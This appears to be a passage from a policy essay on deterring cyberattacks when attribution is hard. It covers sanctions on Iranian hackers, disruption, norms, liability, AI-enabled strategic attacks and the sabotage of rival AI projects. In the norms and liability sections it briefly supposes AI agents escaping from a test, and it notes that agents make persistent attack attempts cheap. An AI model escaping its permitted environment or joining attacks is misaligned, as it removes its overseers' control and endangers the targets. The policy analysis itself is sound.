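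Six days later the government sanctioned five hackers, four of them from the new indictment. According to the U.S. Treasury Department's *Treasury Launches Unprecedented Campaign Against Iranian Regime on Economic D-Day*, they belong to a group that has broken into American energy companies, defence contractors, hospitals and banks since late 2023. Mesri, whom the department had already sanctioned twice, is one of the group's two leaders.

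The two announcements differ on the sponsor. Prosecutors said, in a statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *17 Iranians Charged With Conducting Massive Cyber Theft Campaign* (2026), that the Mabna hackers worked for Iran's Revolutionary Guards and other Iranian bodies. The Treasury ties its group to the intelligence ministry. Both may be right, since hackers can have more than one customer, but the disagreement leaves some doubt about which agency to pressure.

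These sanctions seem unlikely to deter much. The United States had been bombing Iran since February, and the hackers were a small part of a package aimed at nearly 60 people, companies and ships, mostly in the oil trade and weapons procurement. Deterrence requires Iran to believe it would be better off if it stopped hacking. A government already under bombardment and facing a promise to cut "every economic lifeline" has little reason to believe that.

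The Americans' signals were also mixed. During the war, investigators accused Iranian hackers of attacking water systems in at least 12 states, according to *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack* (Greig, 2026). President Trump denied that Iran was responsible for attacks on water facilities, though his government had identified the hackers as Iranian, according to CyberScoop's *Treasury sanctions alleged Iranian hackers as part of ‘economic D-Day’* (2026). The Treasury didn't respond when CyberScoop asked whether the sanctioned men had taken part in the water attacks. An Iranian official couldn't tell from all this which attacks had led to the sanctions.

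Some individuals may welcome the penalty. Hamid Kashfi, who studies Iranian cyberespionage, told Uren that people in Iran had treated being named in sanctions as a "stamp of approval", and that some of those named had received rewards. For them the cost of punishment, *C* in the deterrence formula, would be negative, and better attribution would make hacking more attractive.

The Treasury tried a new way around this by announcing that two of the hackers had stolen data from an Iranian telecommunications company in spring 2025, which could get them into trouble with their employers. Uren asks why anyone in Tehran should believe the claim, which appeared without evidence in the middle of a 5,300-word press release. To turn Iran's government against its hackers, the United States would have to prove the accusation to Iranian officials.

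### Defending without a culprit

Deterrence by denial does not require identifying the attacker. In August 2026 the *Telegraph* reported that Iranian hackers had shut down a small British power plant for four days. Nobody lost power, because the rest of the grid had enough spare capacity to cover the loss, and it would have done so whoever the attackers were.

Siebens and Pytlak doubt that denial deters attacks, even if it protects against them. An army that fails to take a city loses soldiers and tanks, so its next attempt is weaker. Hackers who fail usually lose very little, and they learn something about the defences. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have a 63% chance of at least one success, and 300 have a 95% chance. AI agents can make these attempts cheaply and persistently.

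Defences deter an attacker when they make an attempt cost more than its expected gain. If success is worth 10 and each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, an attempt is worthwhile if it costs less than 0.1. Halving the chance of success lowers that limit to 0.05, which deters attackers whose attempts cost between 0.05 and 0.1 but not those whose attempts cost 0.01. Defenders therefore need to make each attempt more expensive, for example by forcing attackers to use up a rare software flaw, or make success worth less by recovering quickly.

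For biological attacks, Generous and colleagues mention a distributed system of rapid countermeasures, comparable to civil defence. Its great attraction is that it would work against an untraceable virus, a natural one or one released in a laboratory accident. They also note that governments have been very reluctant to pay for protection against threats that may never appear.

### Disrupting attackers continuously

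A government can keep disrupting attackers' infrastructure instead of waiting for an attack and then punishing it. It can seize their web domains, take over their botnets or break into their computers. American strategists call this persistent engagement. On the day of the 2018 congressional elections, US Cyber Command reportedly cut off the internet connection of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company behind many of the fake social media accounts used in the 2016 election.

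Seizing an attacker's domains and servers requires less attribution than punishing the attacker. To seize a domain, the Justice Department has to show a judge that somebody is using it for crime, but not who is funding that crime. Mistakes also do less harm, because the owner of a wrongly seized server loses only the server.

The main weakness of disruption is that attackers rebuild. Suppose a group works for six months before each disruption and then needs two months to recover, so it is idle a quarter of the time. If AI tools cut the recovery to a week, it is idle less than 4% of the time. To get back to a quarter, defenders would have to disrupt it every four weeks, far more often than courts and investigators have managed so far.

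Disruption inside foreign networks is also dangerous because, as Siebens and Pytlak point out, operations meant to defend one country are often indistinguishable from preparations to attack another. A Chinese engineer who finds American code in a power company's network can't tell whether the Americans are watching a hacking group or getting ready to cause a blackout. He may trace the code to the right country and still misjudge its purpose, which further forensic work on the code probably won't reveal.

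### Shared norms

Governments have agreed since 2013 that international law applies in cyberspace, and around three dozen have published how they think it applies. Norms can restrain a government that cares about its reputation or wants others to observe the same limits. They can also make punishment easier to organise, because allies that have already agreed that attacks on hospitals are unacceptable do not have to debate that point when one occurs.

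Norms don't reduce the need for attribution much. Critics who want to shame a government must prove its responsibility to countries that weren't attacked, which takes stronger evidence than a victim needs to retaliate alone. A mistake does less harm, though, because a wrongly accused government suffers embarrassment and can recover from it. Siebens and Pytlak want accusers to state which rule an attack broke, which accusers often fail to do. They conclude that law and norms have deterred little so far because governments enforce them poorly, which means that norms also depend on punishment.

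Norms may help more with accidents, where the responsible party has less to hide. If governments expected one another to report escaped AI agents within a day or two, a victim could learn what had happened before settling on a suspect. It would not need forensics, but it would have to trust the report.

### Making states and companies answer for what leaves their systems

Under a rule of liability, a victim has to show where the attack came from and that whoever controlled the place or the machine should have stopped it. The victim doesn't have to find out who wanted the attack.

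States are hard to punish for attacks from their territory because they are responsible only for what they knowingly allow. A victim can partly solve this problem by notifying the state of the attack. Once Brazil tells Germany that a server in Frankfurt is attacking Brazilian hospitals, Germany is at fault if it fails to act. Brazil doesn't have to find out who rented the server. This is much fairer than punishing every government whose territory an attack passes through, because an innocent government can clear itself by switching off the server.

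Asking governments to investigate attacks from their territory works badly when an attack comes from many countries at once. QTFY's botnet used devices in more than 130 countries, so a victim would have had to notify most of the world's governments, many of which couldn't have found the devices. A government that sponsors the hackers can also promise to investigate and then do nothing. The victim would then know that the government is uncooperative but not that it is guilty, which may still be enough to justify a modest penalty.

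To hold a company liable, investigators must trace the harm to it, but they hardly need to consider its intentions. This rule suits an AI developer whose agents escape from a test. It is less suitable for a cloud company whose customer rents servers for an attack, since the company may have had no reason to suspect the customer. It is least suitable for open-weight models, because even if investigators prove which model an attacker used, its developer couldn't have seen the attack or switched the model off. Lawmakers could make developers liable for releasing a dangerous model, but that would penalize publication and do nothing to deter the attacker.

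### If cyberattacks become strategic

So far governments have been able to tolerate weak deterrence because most cyberattacks do limited damage. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that this may change. Attackers have almost always used cyber weapons for narrow purposes, although people have for decades described the weapons as strategic, meaning capable of broad and lasting effects on a whole country. Sulmeyer gives three reasons for this narrow use: attackers can't predict the effects of an operation with confidence, complicated secrecy rules hinder them, and a sophisticated attack on many targets at once needs more experts than anyone has.

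He expects AI, and especially AI agents, to help most by easing the shortage of experts. If attacking one electricity company takes a team of ten, a country that wants to black out 50 regions at once needs 500 specialists. With capable agents, it might need ten specialists and a large computing budget. The website Just Security (2026) reports that leading models scored close to zero on expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025 and 60% by late that autumn.

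This undermines part of the optimists' case. Anyone on a team might reuse a password, boast to a friend or defect, so a team of ten gives investigators far fewer chances than a team of 500. An attack could be as large as Lindsay had in mind without the large organisation that made it traceable. The need for such an organisation would also help to explain why severe cyberattacks have been rare. If they stay rare after AI has made them easy, that will be stronger evidence that deterrence works than their rarity is now.

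Sulmeyer's other two limits also matter for attribution. An attacker who still can't predict the effects of an attack may intend to disable a port but shut down a whole region's hospitals instead. The victim would see an act of war and judge the attacker's motive and identity accordingly.

Strategic attacks would raise the price of a wrong answer. As in the game-theory models, a government has to be sure enough before it retaliates. With a benefit *B* from punishing a guilty suspect and a harm *H* from punishing an innocent one, the probability of guilt, *β*, must satisfy

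$$\beta B > (1-\beta)H, \qquad\text{that is}\qquad \beta > \frac{H}{B+H}$$

For a mild sanction, with *B* and *H* both equal to 1, the government needs to be more than 50% sure. For a military strike, with *B* equal to 3 and *H* equal to 9 because hitting an innocent country could start a war, it needs to be more than 75% sure. These numbers are invented, but harm to the innocent probably grows faster than the benefit as the response gets harsher. A government would therefore want better evidence after a devastating attack than after a theft of files, but it would have less time to gather it and would face an angry public.

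### Protecting AI projects and threatening them

AI systems are themselves becoming targets. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts from industry, government and civil society, who named a national AI deterrence strategy as one of the most important priorities. The strategy would aim to deter other governments from stealing or sabotaging American AI, particularly model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It would not cover most attacks that people carry out with AI.

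Gekker and colleagues propose a detailed, largely secret policy for officials and a short public statement for adversaries. The policy would set out in advance how the government would respond to different kinds of attack, including when the accused government denied responsibility. They judge that the United States generally succeeds in tracing major cyber operations but finds it harder to prove its case in public. Deciding beforehand how to act on a confident but private judgement would help with this problem, and the game-theory models also support such a commitment. No office in the American government is currently responsible for setting this policy.

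They see a risk that a public statement would show attackers which companies are most worth attacking. The strategy also can't solve the problem of theft by itself. A thief who copies a model leaves the original in place, so the company may not notice, and nobody can retaliate for a theft they don't know about.

A very different proposal would use sabotage as the threat. In March 2025 Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argued that a government would sabotage a rival's AI project before letting the rival gain sole control of vastly superior AI. The sabotage might start with covert cyberattacks on the training of a model and go as far as bombing data centres. If every government expects this, none should try to gain such control. They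 called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

A government threatening sabotage can fairly easily identify its target, since large data centres are hard to hide and their owners are usually known. The victim would find it much harder to recognise an attack and identify the attacker. Training a large model often goes wrong for ordinary reasons, such as faulty chips or bad data, so engineers might spend weeks looking for a bug without realising that somebody had planted it. Covert sabotage would then delay the project without deterring anyone. Even if the engineers found proof of sabotage, several governments would have had a motive, and the victim might retaliate against the wrong one.

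Like any coercive attacker, a saboteur who wants to deter has to let the victim know who is responsible. But an open admission invites retaliation, which the kind of deterrence strategy that Gekker and colleagues recommend would promise. Generous and colleagues worry that a lead of a few months in AI could provoke strikes on a rival's AI infrastructure, and that nobody knows how such strikes would escalate. A firmer promise to punish sabotage gives a saboteur more reason to make the damage look like an accident or another country's work.
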